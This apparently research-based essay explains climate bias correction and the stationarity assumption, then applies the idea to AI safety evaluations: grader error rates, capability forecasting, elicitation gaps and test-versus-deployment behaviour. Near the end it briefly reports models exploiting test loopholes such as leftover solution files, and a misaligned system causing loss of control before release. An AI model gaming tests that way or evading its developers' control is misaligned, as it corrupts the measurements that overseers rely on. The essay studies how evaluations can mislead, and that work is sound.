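# Does the stationarity assumption in climate bias correction warn against extrapolating AI safety evaluations to future systems?

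## What is climate bias correction, and what does it assume?

Bias correction, or bias adjustment, is a statistical procedure for removing known errors from climate model output. Climate scientists run a model over past decades, compare the result with weather records to estimate the model's error, and then remove that error from its simulation of the future. *Bias Adjustment and the Question of Usable Climate Information* (Spuler, Wessel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a near-standard step in climate impact work, and national adaptation plans and central banks' climate scenarios use bias-corrected data. The procedure assumes that the error will be the same in a warmer climate as it was in the past, which nobody can check directly.

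### Why the output needs correcting

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. It divides the Earth into a three-dimensional grid of boxes. For each box, it solves equations that describe how energy and matter move, passes the results to the neighbouring boxes, and repeats this for the next time step. According to a briefing by the Royal Meteorological Society, the boxes of a global model are typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide, and a time step lasts from a few minutes to about half an hour. Regional models cover a smaller area with boxes of 10 to 50 kilometres. Scientists test a model by starting it from past conditions, often those of 1850, and feeding in the historical record of greenhouse gases, volcanic activity and solar intensity. According to *Climate Models*, an explainer from the US agency NOAA, if the output matches the observed climate well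 enough, scientists assume that the model's simulations of the future are valid too.

A grid box 100 kilometres wide is too coarse to capture much of what makes local weather. A thunderstorm is much smaller than the box, and a mountain range becomes a gentle rise. Modellers therefore represent small-scale processes with simplified formulas called parameterisations, which leave errors that tend to go in the same direction. Most models send winter storms from the Atlantic across Europe too far south, and many produce too many days of very light rain. Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations* that even global mean surface temperature comes out wrong.

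They define a bias as the systematic difference between a property of the modelled climate and the same property of the real one. This excludes differences that arise only because the sample of years is small. The property has to be a long-run statistic, such as a mean or a variance, because a climate simulation does not forecast particular days. Its weather for 3 July 1998 is unrelated to the real weather that day, but its average July should resemble the real average July. A model may do well on one statistic and badly on another. Teutschbein and Seibert (2013), in *Is bias correction of regional climate model (RCM) simulations possible*, warn that errors can cancel in the mean while the variability remains wrong. The observations are often partly modelled too, since gridded weather records use calculated values to fill the gaps between measuring stations.

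Someone who wants to know only how much the average temperature will rise can subtract the simulated past from the simulated future, which cancels any constant error. But most of the effects that planners care about, such as frost days or dry days, depend on absolute thresholds. A model that runs 2°C too warm simulates a −1°C night as +1°C and misses the frost. Impact models, which translate weather into river flow or crop yields, can magnify such errors because they often respond non-linearly. For this reason, *Climate2Energy* (2025), a framework for including climate change in energy system planning, corrects the simulated weather before converting it into energy data.

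### Mean correction and quantile mapping

Every correction starts from a calibration period, a stretch of past years for which both a simulation and observations exist. The simplest methods adjust only the mean. Maraun (2012), in *Nonstationarities of regional climate model biases in European seasonal mean temperature*, sets out one version for temperature and one for precipitation. For temperature the bias is a difference:

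bias = simulated past mean − observed past mean

corrected value = simulated value − bias

If the average July temperature over the calibration period is 20°C in the model and 18°C in the observations, the model's bias is +2°C. The correction subtracts that bias, so a simulated July average of 24°C for the 2080s becomes 22°C.

For precipitation the bias is a ratio, which among other things keeps the correction from producing negative rainfall:

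bias = simulated past mean ÷ observed past mean

corrected value = simulated value ÷ bias

If a climate model simulates 1,000 millimetres of rain a year where gauges recorded 800, its bias, expressed as a ratio, is 1.25. Dividing by that ratio corrects a simulated future year of 900 millimetres to 720. Subtracting the past excess of 200 millimetres would give 700 instead. Choosing between the two methods requires a guess about whether the error grows in proportion to rainfall or stays a fixed amount.

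Both methods treat hot and cold days, or wet and dry ones, alike. Quantile mapping is more flexible. It replaces each simulated value with the observed value of the same rank:

x_corrected = F_obs⁻¹(F_model(x))

Here x is the simulated value. F_model is the model's cumulative distribution function over the calibration period, so F_model(x) is the share of simulated days at or below x. F_obs is the same function for the observations. Its inverse, F_obs⁻¹, takes a share of days and returns the observed temperature that has that share of days at or below it.

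Suppose the calibration period is only five days long. In ascending order, the model's temperatures are 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26°C, and the observed temperatures are 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23°C. Four of the five simulated temperatures are at or below 22, so F_model(22) = 0.8. The observed temperature at the same position is 20, so this method changes a simulated 22 to 20. It also lowers 26 by three degrees, leaves 14 unchanged and raises 10 by one degree. The mean correction would lower all five by one degree.

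The method has trouble with simulated values outside the calibration range. If the future simulation contains a day of 30°C, hotter than any calibration day in the model, the formula taken literally returns 23, the hottest observed day, just as it does for a simulated 26. Practitioners need some further rule. One option is to keep the correction that applied to the hottest calibration day, minus three degrees, which gives 27. Another is to fit a straight line through the pairs of ranked values and extend it. *Assessing the impact of climate change and rising temperatures on life insurance* (2026) uses such a line, fitted on 2000–2014 and applied to projections for 2025–2100. In the five-day example the line is 3.5 + 0.75x, which turns 30 into 26, and the five days provide no basis for choosing between 26 and 27.

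The line also reduces the projected warming. Its slope is 0.75, so 4 degrees of simulated warming become 3. Some newer variants, such as quantile delta mapping, are designed to preserve the change that the model simulates, but they still assume that the model's past error is a good guide to its future error.

### The stationarity assumption

The stationarity assumption is the premise that a correction fitted under past conditions stays valid under new ones. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses this term in its Sixth Assessment Report (2021). Studies that rely on the assumption seldom defend it at length. *Climate2Energy* calibrates on 1995–2015, corrects projections for 2080–2100, and assumes a stationary bias "as is commonly done". *ClimTip-GML* (2026), a dataset for studying the impacts of climate tipping events, fits its correction on 1979–2000 and applies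 it to entire simulations, although abrupt climate shifts are the conditions least like those two decades.

What the assumption demands depends on the method. With a mean correction, some algebra makes it plain. The future bias equals the past bias only if

simulated future − observed future = simulated past − observed past,

and moving the terms around gives

simulated future − simulated past = observed future − observed past.

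So a mean correction for temperature is exactly right only if the model's error is in its baseline temperature and not in the amount of warming. For precipitation, the model has to get the percentage change right. Quantile mapping instead assumes that if a simulated 22°C corresponded to a real 20°C in 1990, it still will in 2085.

There is good reason to doubt the first of these. A model has a bias because it misrepresents some physical process, and Maraun argues that the same imperfect physics will generally give it the wrong local response to greenhouse gases. For example, evaporation from damp soil cools the air in summer. A model whose soil is too dry lacks some of that cooling, and Maraun and colleagues report that such models tend to exaggerate future summer warming. If one of them runs 2 degrees too warm today and simulates 5 degrees of warming when the real figure is 4, its bias grows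 to 3 degrees. Snow causes a similar problem in mountains. As it melts, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight and the warming speeds up. A model too coarse to contain the mountains misses this effect, and a correction based on today's temperatures cannot add it.

Evidence that temperature biases depend on temperature dates back to at least 2008. *On the need for bias correction of regional climate change projections* (Christensen, Boberg and colleagues, 2008) concluded that assuming a constant bias can have significant limitations once the warmest months are 4 to 6 degrees warmer than at present. *Temperature Dependent Climate Projection Deficiencies in CMIP5 Models* (Boberg and Christensen, 2013) compared 34 global models with observations for 26 land regions. In most regions, many models had a warm bias in warm periods, and the bias varied with temperature.

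Some climate scientists take this as an argument for quantile mapping, which corrects hot days differently from mild ones. They think it also repairs part of the model's exaggerated warming. Maraun and colleagues object that the method learns its corrections from day-to-day weather, and that these may not apply to long-term change. A day of 25°C may be a rare sunny day in the present climate and an overcast, rainy one in a warmer climate. Because the air masses differ, there is no particular reason to expect the same model error on both days. The objection seems to me the stronger position as a general rule, though the correction may still be defensible in a region where the cause of the bias is well understood.

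A bias can also appear to change when the model's error in each kind of weather stays the same. Suppose a model is 3 degrees too warm on sunny days and exactly right on cloudy ones. If half of the days are sunny, the average bias is 1.5 degrees. If 80 per cent are sunny, it is 2.4 degrees. Maraun calls this a mixture-related change. He distinguishes it from changes that come purely from sampling, which can occur because thirty years of data may contain too few rainstorms in a dry region to estimate the bias reliably. More data would help with a sampling problem, and correcting each weather type separately would help with a changing mixture, but neither would fix a model that responds wrongly to warming.

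Weather forecasters have corrected their models statistically for decades, and they find out within days whether a correction still works. Climate researchers can't check a projection for 2085 this way. As Teutschbein and Seibert note, nobody can evaluate the stationarity assumption directly for the future climate, so researchers have had to devise indirect tests.

### When a correction does harm

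A correction can be worth making even if the assumption is false. Maraun gives a rule for how false the assumption has to be before the correction makes matters worse. If the past bias is b and the future bias is f, subtracting b from every future value leaves a bias of f − b, which is the change in the bias.

The correction reduces the future bias f if the bias left after subtracting the past bias b is smaller in magnitude, that is, if |f − b| < |f|. Squaring both sides and cancelling f² gives b² < 2fb. If b is positive, this simplifies to f > b/2, so the correction increases the error only if the future bias is less than half the past bias, which includes every case where the bias has changed sign. If b is negative, the inequality between f and b/2 is reversed.

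With a past bias of +2 degrees, four possible futures look like this:

| Future bias, uncorrected | Bias left after correction | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | falls from 3 to 1 |
| +1 | −1 | stays at 1 |
| +0.5 | −1.5 | rises from 0.5 to 1.5 |
| −1 | −3 | rises from 1 to 3 |

In the first row, the bias has grown by half, so the stationarity assumption fails, but the correction still removes two thirds of the error. The second row is the break-even point, where the correction leaves the size of the error unchanged. In the third, the model has become more accurate in the new climate, and the correction makes its output worse by subtracting a bias that has mostly disappeared. In the last, the values are already wrong in the direction that the correction moves them, so the error grows. The correction can reduce or increase the error by at most 2 degrees, the size of the past bias.

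The same reasoning applies to ratios for precipitation, where the break-even point is the square root of the past ratio. If a model overstated past rainfall by 25 per cent, dividing by that ratio improves the projection only if the model still overstates future rainfall by more than about 12 per cent.

The rule is easy to satisfy, but satisfying it only means that the corrected output is more accurate than the raw output. If the future bias were +5 degrees, the correction would be an improvement but would still leave an error of 3 degrees, larger than anything in the calibration period. The user would get no warning, because a mean correction makes the average error over the calibration period zero by construction, whatever happens later. Maraun and colleagues have this problem in mind when they caution that bias correction may hide a model's lack of credibility.

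### The question for AI safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or tends to do, to inform a decision about its risk. For example, a developer might test whether a system can carry out a cyberattack before deciding whether to release it. Such tests have systematic errors of their own. Evaluators can estimate and correct these errors only on existing systems, but many of the decisions that matter most concern more capable future systems. Do corrections and calibrations fitted on today's AI systems fail on more capable ones, as climate corrections can fail in a warmer world? There appears to be no literature on this comparison, so the evidence has to come separately from climate science and research on AI evaluation.

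## How well does the assumption hold as the climate warms?

In most tests, the stationarity assumption holds well enough for a corrected simulation to be more accurate than the raw one, but in some places and seasons it fails badly. The main evidence comes from perfect-model tests, in which one simulation stands in for reality so that researchers know the future they are trying to predict. Some of these tests show that a correction's errors grow as the climate warms. The usual checks on past data give little sign of this.

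### How a perfect-model test works

A perfect-model test, also called a pseudo-reality test, replaces the real world with a simulated one whose future is available. It has four steps:

1. Researchers choose one climate simulation as the stand-in for reality. They treat its past as the observations and set its future aside.
2. They compare the past of a second simulation with those observations and fit a correction.
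3. They apply the correction to the second simulation's future.
4. They compare the result with the future that they set aside.

Suppose the average July temperature in the model standing in for the real climate is 18°C in the past and 22°C in the future, while the second model simulates 20°C and 25°C. The correction subtracts the past bias of 2 degrees from the second model's future temperature, which gives 23°C. That is 1 degree too warm, compared with 3 degrees without the correction, so the correction helps even though the bias has grown from 2 to 3 degrees.

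The model that stands in for reality has to supply a complete record of both periods, but it doesn't have to be free of errors. Some researchers pair two independently built models, which may respond differently to greenhouse gases. Others treat a detailed simulation as reality and correct a blurred copy of it. The second design is an easier test, because the copy warms almost exactly as much as the original.

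A perfect-model test gives firmer evidence that the assumption fails than that it holds. If two models project different amounts of warming for the Alps, at least one of them is wrong, but models that agree may share the same error. Maraun therefore treats his own test as a way to find where the assumption is likely to fail.

### Where corrections fail in Europe

Maraun used four regional climate models from institutes in Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden, all with grid boxes 25 kilometres wide. All four took sea temperatures and the weather at the edges of their region from the same global simulation, so any disagreement between them had to come from the regional models themselves. He treated each model in turn as reality, which gave six different pairs. For each pair, he fitted a mean correction for each season on 1970–1999 and checked it on 2070–2099.

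On average, correction considerably improved the future simulations in many regions and in all seasons. Temperature biases changed least over the open Atlantic and the Mediterranean, where the shared sea temperatures largely determine air temperature. Real projections lack this advantage because global models also simulate sea temperatures with errors.

In winter, the biases changed most over the Barents Sea, the White Sea, the Gulf of Bothnia and the Alps. Correction could make the future simulation worse in these places. In summer, large errors remained in southern France and the Iberian Peninsula. In central Europe, summer correction barely helped on average and did harm in some areas. For each grid box, Maraun also looked at the pair of models for which correction worked worst. For these pairs, temperature correction helped in only some regions. Precipitation correction did better, causing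 little damage even for the worst pairs, except around the Mediterranean and in North Africa in summer.

Maraun traced the temperature failures to processes that strengthen or weaken warming. In the Alps, the models lost different amounts of year-round snow, so they differed in how much sunlight the ground reflected. Over the northern seas, they differed more in reflectivity than in ice cover, which suggests that they used different formulas for the reflectivity of ice. In summer, they differed mainly in clouds, and drying soil may have amplified the effect of that difference. He calls the resulting changes in bias "sensitivity-related" because they come from a wrong response to greenhouse gases.

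Around the Mediterranean, the changes in rainfall bias seem to come mostly from chance, because summer storms there are rare. Maraun checked this by averaging the rainfall over larger areas. Chance errors at neighbouring points partly cancel in an average, whereas an error in the response to warming would tend to affect the whole region and remain. The averaging greatly reduced the changes in bias, and Maraun calls them variability-related and only apparent. They still make the correction less accurate, because part of the bias it removes was due to chance. Spuler and colleagues add that many climate variables fluctuate from decade to decade, so the choice of calibration years can strongly affect the result.

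Maraun did not estimate biases separately for each type of weather, so his test could not detect mixture-related changes, which arise when some types become more common. He argues that such changes matter little in practice, since sensitivity and chance account for the strongest changes he found. His argument is reasonable for seasonal averages, but it is weak evidence about extremes, which arise from different processes. He recommends analyzing extremes separately.

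### How errors grow with warming

An experiment on daily maximum temperatures in the United States tested how the error depends on the amount of warming. It used two futures, one hotter than the other, because comparing the past with a single future cannot show this. The researchers treated a simulation with 25-kilometre boxes as reality and blurred it to boxes of about 200 kilometres. They then used a method related to quantile mapping to recover the lost local detail, fitting it on 1979–2008 and applying it to 2086–2095.

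In the milder future, land temperatures were 5.0 degrees higher than in the historical period, and the average size of the daily error was 18.5 per cent larger. In the hotter future, temperatures were 7.2 degrees higher and the error was 38.6 per cent larger. The first 5 degrees therefore added about 3.7 per cent per degree, and the next 2.2 degrees added about 9 per cent per degree. Two futures are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but over this range the error grew faster than the warming. The task itself had not become harder, since the uncorrected blurred data differed from the detailed data by an average of 1.51 degrees in the historical period, 1.50 in the milder future and 1.47 in the hotter one.

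The national average hides large local differences. In the hotter future, Iowa warmed about 3 degrees more than south-eastern Florida, yet its errors grew by less than 15 per cent, while errors on the coast around Miami grew more than fivefold. At one point near Miami, the average error reached 7.3 degrees, about as much as the average warming over land. Errors grew most in summer and hardly at all in winter.

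The failures seem to depend more on how often future temperatures fall outside the calibration range than on the amount of warming. Near the coast, blurring mixes mild ocean air into the land boxes, so the blurred temperatures vary little from day to day. Modest warming then makes many days hotter than any in the calibration data. Inland temperatures vary more, so a larger warming may still leave most days within the range. Sea breezes and other coastal effects probably also contribute to the failures.

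The timing of the errors supports this explanation. The researchers fitted the method separately for each calendar month, using data from that month and two weeks on either side. In spring and autumn, the errors were larger at the warm end of a month, such as late April or early November, when days are most likely to be hotter than anything in that month's calibration data.

### The cap at past maxima

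Standard quantile mapping has a cruder form of the same weakness. Vrac, Loukos and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Quantile-Mapping-Based Methods in a Climate Change Context?*, tested it on daily temperature and precipitation in Europe under a very high emissions scenario. They treated a regional simulation with grid boxes 0.11 degrees (roughly 12 kilometres) wide as reality, averaged it into boxes 2 degrees wide, and used quantile mapping to try to recover the original. They calibrated the corrections on 1981–2010 and tested them on 2071–2100.

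Over the calibration period, quantile mapping performed about as well on most measures as a newer method, the cumulative distribution function transform (CDF-t). Over the future period, their performance diverged. In October, the month covered by the main results, quantile mapping underestimated the 98th percentile of daily temperature, which one day in fifty exceeds, by about 2.5 degrees. It typically overestimated the October mean by only 0.2 degrees, so checking the mean would have missed the problem. In Athens, the corrected temperatures were less accurate than the uncorrected ones.

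The error is large for the hottest days because literal quantile mapping caps every value at the highest temperature observed in the calibration period. In the Athens results, a run of future days with different temperatures in the stand-in all receive the same corrected temperature.

CDF-t avoids the cap by estimating what the observed distribution will look like in the future before it maps any values. The estimate is

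F_obs,future(z) = F_obs,past(F_model,past⁻¹(F_model,future(z)))

To read the formula, start with a temperature z and work outwards:

- Find the share of future simulated days at or below z.
- Find the temperature that had the same share of days at or below it in the past simulation.
- Find the share of past observed days at or below that temperature.

CDF-t uses this last share to estimate the share of real future days at or below z. It then replaces each simulated future value with the value at the same rank in the estimated future distribution.

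In the earlier five-day example, the two hottest simulated days were 22 and 26°C, and the two hottest observed days were 20 and 23°C. Suppose every day in the future simulation is 6 degrees warmer, so the two hottest are 28 and 32°C. Literal quantile mapping turns both into 23°C. CDF-t, using straight lines to fill the gaps between data points, turns them into 26 and 29°C, which are the two hottest observed temperatures plus the 6 degrees of simulated warming.

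CDF-t still needs a stationarity assumption, which is that the relationship between the model's distribution and the real one stays the same. It also largely accepts the simulated warming as correct. The European test favoured that approach, because the simulation that Vrac and colleagues corrected was a smoothed copy of their stand-in for reality, so its warming was nearly right by construction. They acknowledge that all of its bias came from the smoothing, whereas real global models have other errors too. They also used only one pair of global and regional models, and two of the researchers had helped to develop CDF-t.

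The test is good evidence against literal quantile mapping, but weaker evidence that CDF-t would do well when the model warms by the wrong amount. Practitioners can also remove the cap without CDF-t, for example by applying the correction for the hottest calibration day to any hotter days.

### When preserving the trend is a mistake

Trend-preserving methods correct a climate model's output while aiming to leave the simulated change intact. Maraun and colleagues describe the choice of whether to use them as a dilemma, because a correction should not alter a plausible change, but preserving an implausible one passes the model's error on to the user. Standard quantile mapping alters the trend, but not necessarily for a physical reason.

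Maraun and colleagues illustrate the problem with spring temperatures in California's Sierra Nevada. A regional model with 3-kilometre boxes simulates the strongest warming high in the mountains, where the snow melts. A coarse global model spreads the warming smoothly across the region. Quantile mapping corrects the global model's present temperatures in each valley and on each ridge, but the corrected future warming then varies from place to place regardless of altitude. A trend-preserving correction would keep the smooth warming. They do not know that the regional model is right, but they consider both corrected versions of the global model highly implausible.

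According to Spuler and colleagues, even trend-preserving methods alter trends, especially in the measures that matter for impacts. For example, a model might simulate four nights at 1, 2, 3 and 4°C and then warm them all by 2 degrees, with no frost in either period. Subtracting a bias of 2 degrees from every value makes the past nights −1, 0, 1 and 2°C and the future ones 1, 2, 3 and 4°C, so there is now one frosty night in the past and none in the future. The correction preserves the 2 degrees of warming but changes the trend in frost.

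### Evidence that biases persist

Other researchers have found biases to be very stable. Krinner and Flanner (2018), in *Striking stationarity of large-scale climate model bias patterns under strong climate change*, compared simulations of the pre-industrial climate with simulations of a climate with four times as much carbon dioxide. They mapped each model's bias in the pre-industrial climate, then tried to identify the same model from a large set of bias maps for the hotter climate, using only the correlation between maps. They chose the right model in almost all cases, which would be extremely unlikely if a model's bias patterns in the two climates were unrelated.

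Two features of the 2018 test limit what it shows about bias correction. Krinner, Codron and colleagues (2020) explain in *Corrections de biais dans et/ou pour des projections régionales avec LMDZ* that the test measured each model's bias against the average of all the models. That average is a sensible reference because it is more accurate at the global scale than any individual model, but it hides errors that all the models share. The test also compared maps of bias by correlation, which ignores the size of the bias. If a model's bias doubled everywhere, the new map would correlate perfectly with the old one, yet a mean correction would remove only half of the new error. The test therefore shows that a model's errors keep their geographic pattern, but not that they keep their size, which a correction also requires.

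Krinner and colleagues describe a more direct test with three atmospheric models. For each one, they treated an ocean–atmosphere model from a different research centre as reality. The correction works inside the atmospheric model while it runs. During a calibration run for 1981–2000, they nudged the model's winds and temperatures towards the reference at each time step and recorded the adjustments. The average adjustment for each time of year then became a fixed term in the model's equations and stayed there for future runs.

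The corrections kept roughly 80 per cent of their benefit up to about 3 degrees of global warming, which the high-emission scenario reached around 2070. After a century of strong warming, more than half of the benefit remained on average, with few exceptions. Correction also kept the typical patterns of year-to-year variation closer to those of the reference, although it did not target them directly.

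One of the exceptions shows how a correction can become harmful. ARPEGE, a French atmospheric model, simulated lower pressure over the Southern Ocean in 1981–2000 than the model standing in for reality, so the correction raised ARPEGE's pressure. During the twenty-first century, pressure there fell sharply in the reference model but not in ARPEGE, which closed most of the gap while the correction stayed the same. After 2080, the bias had shrunk below the break-even point of half its original size, so the corrected model simulated surface pressure less accurately than the uncorrected one.

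These results are compatible with the failures in the Alps and around Miami, because a bias is more likely to persist if its cause does. The stable biases are mainly in large-scale winds, temperature and pressure, and the fixed push acts only above the layer of air next to the ground. Maraun and colleagues attribute many circulation errors to a coarse grid and oversimplified mountains, which are the same in every simulated century. The unstable biases depend on snow, sea ice, soil moisture and clouds, which change with warming.

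The researchers also apply different standards of success. Krinner and colleagues ask whether the corrected model simulates a more realistic future than the uncorrected one. The experiment on American temperatures tested whether the errors stayed as small as in the historical period. They grew, but the correction recovered some of the local detail even in the hotter future. A correction can therefore remain useful on average even when its past accuracy is a poor guide to its future accuracy. That is acceptable for someone who only has to choose between raw and corrected data, but not for an engineer who sizes a drainage system on the assumption that the error is still as small as it was in the calibration period.

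Researchers can check seasonal forecasts, which look months ahead, against observations. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* compares the biases of several forecasting models in a training period and a separate test period. Most of the models had a warmer bias in the test period. In four of them the change was relatively large, because the models warmed substantially between the two periods while the observations cooled. The change was also larger for longer forecasts. So biases can shift between two observed periods, long before a century of warming has passed.

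### Why checks on past data miss the failures

Practitioners usually test a correction by cross-validation, fitting it on some of the past years and checking it on the rest. This is a demanding test for weather forecasts, which aim to match particular days. Climate simulations don't, so the test can only compare long-run statistics, such as the average or the share of very wet days. Quantile mapping forces these statistics to match in the years used for fitting, so they will also match in the remaining years unless the climate or the simulation changed substantially in between.

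Maraun and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately absurd correction. They used quantile mapping to "correct" daily temperatures over the Southern Ocean into daily winter rainfall over central Europe. They fitted the mapping on 1961–1980 and checked it on 1981–2000. The maps of average and heavy rainfall looked reasonable for the later period. The corrected distribution looked acceptable even in the grid box that contains Venice, where average rainfall had risen by 28 per cent between the two periods while the Southern Ocean temperature had fallen by 0.29 degrees.

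The absurd correction passes because quantile mapping uses only the rank of each input. If the house numbers 3, 8, 15, 31 and 40 replace the model's output, the method still returns the five observed temperatures of 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23°C exactly. New house numbers from the same street would have a similar distribution, so the correction would pass cross-validation. Spuler and colleagues report another such demonstration by Chandel and colleagues, who turned a random field into something statistically similar to real observations.

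A better check is to examine something the correction did not adjust, such as the order of events. At Piura in Peru, extreme rain comes in clusters during El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Maraun and colleagues corrected a global model that lacked these clusters. Afterwards, the model's distribution of daily rainfall matched observations perfectly, but the extreme days were still scattered across the wrong years.

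Temperature differences between two places can reveal a similar fault. Three Rivers in California lies about 300 metres higher than Fresno and is usually cooler. On about 7 per cent of spring days, Fresno is colder because cold air collects in the valley. A corrected global model reproduced the average difference of 2 degrees but never the reversal. Practitioners could run such checks on past data, but Spuler and colleagues find that they seldom do.

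Some failures of bias correction appear only when the climate changes. Maraun and colleagues found one with the global model FGOALS-g2, which places the peak of western Europe's winter rainfall about 20 degrees of latitude too far south. As the climate warms, the model's storm track moves north, but after a mean correction the rainfall peak moves south.

An example with invented figures shows how this happens. Rainfall is in millimetres per day, and the correction divides each future value by the ratio of simulated to observed past rainfall.

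| Latitude | Observed past | Simulated past | Simulated future | Corrected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55°N | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 45°N | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 35°N | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.7 |

The simulated peak moves north, from 35°N to 45°N. That raises simulated rainfall at 45°N by 50%, and the correction applies the same percentage increase to the observed rainfall there. But the observed peak was at 55°N, so the extra rain at 45°N moves the corrected peak south. The correction preserves the simulated percentage change at every latitude but reverses the direction of the shift.

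This reversal does not always happen. When Krinner and colleagues corrected an atmospheric model itself rather than its output, the belt of westerly winds around Antarctica moved south by a similar distance in the corrected and uncorrected runs. The result also depends on the climate model. Maraun and colleagues applied their rainfall correction to a second global model, MPI-ESM-MR, whose storm track is nearly in the right place, and the northward shift remained. Comparing the two corrected models with past average rainfall could not have revealed this difference, because the correction makes both match the observations exactly.

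## Which parts of an AI safety evaluation make the same assumption?

Evaluators assume stationarity when they interpret one AI system's result using an error rate, trend or gap that they estimated on other systems. They do this in at least four situations: using an automated grader, forecasting capabilities, estimating a system's full ability from its test score, and inferring its behaviour in use from its behaviour under test.

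### The bias of a test

In AI, the counterpart of simulation minus observation is the test reading minus the true value of whatever the evaluators want to know. In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish capabilities, which are what a system can do when people push it to its limits, from propensities, which are what it tends to do by default. Either can be the true value. If c stands for the capability of the system under test, the bias is

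b(c) = test reading − true value

and a correction that evaluators estimated on today's systems stays valid if

b(future) = b(today).

Capability corresponds to warming in this comparison because it moves a system away from the conditions used for calibration. Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, since a system can get better at programming without getting better at biology.

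Suppose a model completes 40% of the hacking tasks in a test. Evaluators then spend weeks improving its prompts and tools, and find that it can complete 55%. The bias is −15 points. When a later model scores 60%, subtracting that bias gives 75%. But the later model may need less help, so suppose its true figure is 65%. The uncorrected score would then be 5 points too low, and the corrected one 10 points too high. The break-even rule from climate science applies unchanged. The correction does harm because the bias has shrunk to less than half its old size.

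For some risks, nobody can observe the true value. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer, evaluators do not carry out biological attacks to see whether a model helps. They measure proxies, such as whether the model gives accurate scientific information or shortens the time needed to plan an attack.

Even an exam score has no definite bias until evaluators say what it is meant to measure. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference, which presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable at a task. The US standards agency NIST, in *New Report* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized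 accuracy also include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

### Measuring a future system and predicting one

Evaluators can test a new system once it exists, with an instrument they calibrated on older systems, or they can try to predict its abilities before anyone has built it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) stress that people can interact directly with an existing model but can only infer the capabilities of a future one. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

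The notation shows what each use requires. An evaluator who measures the new system takes its reading and subtracts the old bias. The error in the result is

b(future) − b(today),

which is the same as in climate bias correction. A forecaster has no reading yet and must put a predicted one in its place, so the error becomes

(predicted reading − actual reading) + (b(future) − b(today)).

In the hacking example, a forecaster who expected the later model to score 70% would add 15 points and arrive at 85%, when the truth is 65%. Half of the 20-point error comes from the forecast and half from the change in bias. A forecast of 50% would have produced the right answer, but only because the two errors cancelled out. Comparing forecast test scores with later test scores measures only the forecast error, so it would not detect a change in the bias, even if the bias doubled.

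Climate scientists are better off here because their model gives them simulated values for 2085 to correct, while AI evaluators have no test results for a system that does not exist yet.

Developers could avoid prediction if it were always safe to build a system first and test it afterwards. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work against misuse, because a developer can decide not to release a dangerous model. They think it may fail for a misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, because training it and using it inside the company could cause a loss of control before release.

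Developers have tried to solve this problem in their safety plans by testing for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. If a test finds no precursor, the developer assumes that building a somewhat larger model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that it arrives before the next scheduled test, or a third factor may produce both at the same time. In either case, the developer has assumed that the precursor will appear first, and early enough for a test to catch it, which nobody has established for future systems.

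### What evaluators hold constant

| Where | What evaluators estimate on existing models | What they assume about a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | How often the automated grader accepts right and wrong answers | The grader makes mistakes at the same rates |
| Forecasting | A trend that relates capability to time or to inputs such as computing power | The new model continues the trend |
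| Elicitation | How far real ability exceeds the test score | The gap is the same size |
| Behaviour | How far conduct in use differs from conduct under test | The difference is the same, often zero |

An automated grader is a language model that marks another model's answers. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Evaluators can estimate both by having people mark a sample of the same answers. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of right answers and, mistakenly, 20% of wrong ones. The true share of right answers is then

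true share = (share accepted − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20).

If the grader accepts 62% of a model's answers, the formula gives 60%. If it accepts 76% of a better model's answers, the formula gives 80%. The bias is therefore +2 points for the weaker model and −4 for the stronger, although the grader has not changed. An evaluator who subtracted the old bias would report 74% for the stronger model, 6 points too low. As with subtracting or dividing to correct rainfall, what has to stay constant depends on the form of the correction. Subtracting the bias assumes that b(future) = b(today), whereas the formula above assumes constant error rates.

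Comparisons between models can depend on the same assumption even when they use no formula. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to use the same graders and scoring criteria for every model, so that differences in scores reflect the outputs and not how they were judged. This is sensible, but the scores are comparable only if the graders judge each model's answers equally well. The network also tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. A sample of last year's answers is representative only if the grader is as reliable on this year's.

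When evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, they often have no estimate of the remaining gap to carry forward. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can establish a lower bound on capability but never an upper one. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in one benchmark, and 71% at the first attempt once other researchers had given it better supporting software. In the notation used here, they claim to know that the bias is negative, but not how large it is. Even the sign is less certain than that, because models sometimes score too high by using loopholes, such as finding solution files left in the test environment, according to the network's guidance.

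Evaluators usually don't correct the results of behavioural tests for bias, which amounts to assuming that the bias is zero and will stay zero. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind safety tests in which evaluators infer a model's general tendencies from its answers to questions. The first, scaffold-generalization, is that the results carry over to the forms in which people deploy the model, such as an agent with tools. The second, situation-generalization, is that they carry over to the situations the model meets in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world performance, and finds current methods unreliable for both capabilities and propensities. Evaluators could manage this gap if they knew its size and it stayed constant.

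### Which changes defeat a correction

Maraun's three kinds of bias change in climate models all have counterparts in the grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers.

Chance alone can change the estimate. If the grader accepted 10 of only 50 answers that people had marked wrong, the estimate would be 20%, but another 50 could easily have given 7 or 13, which is 14% or 26%. A larger sample reduces this variability-related change.

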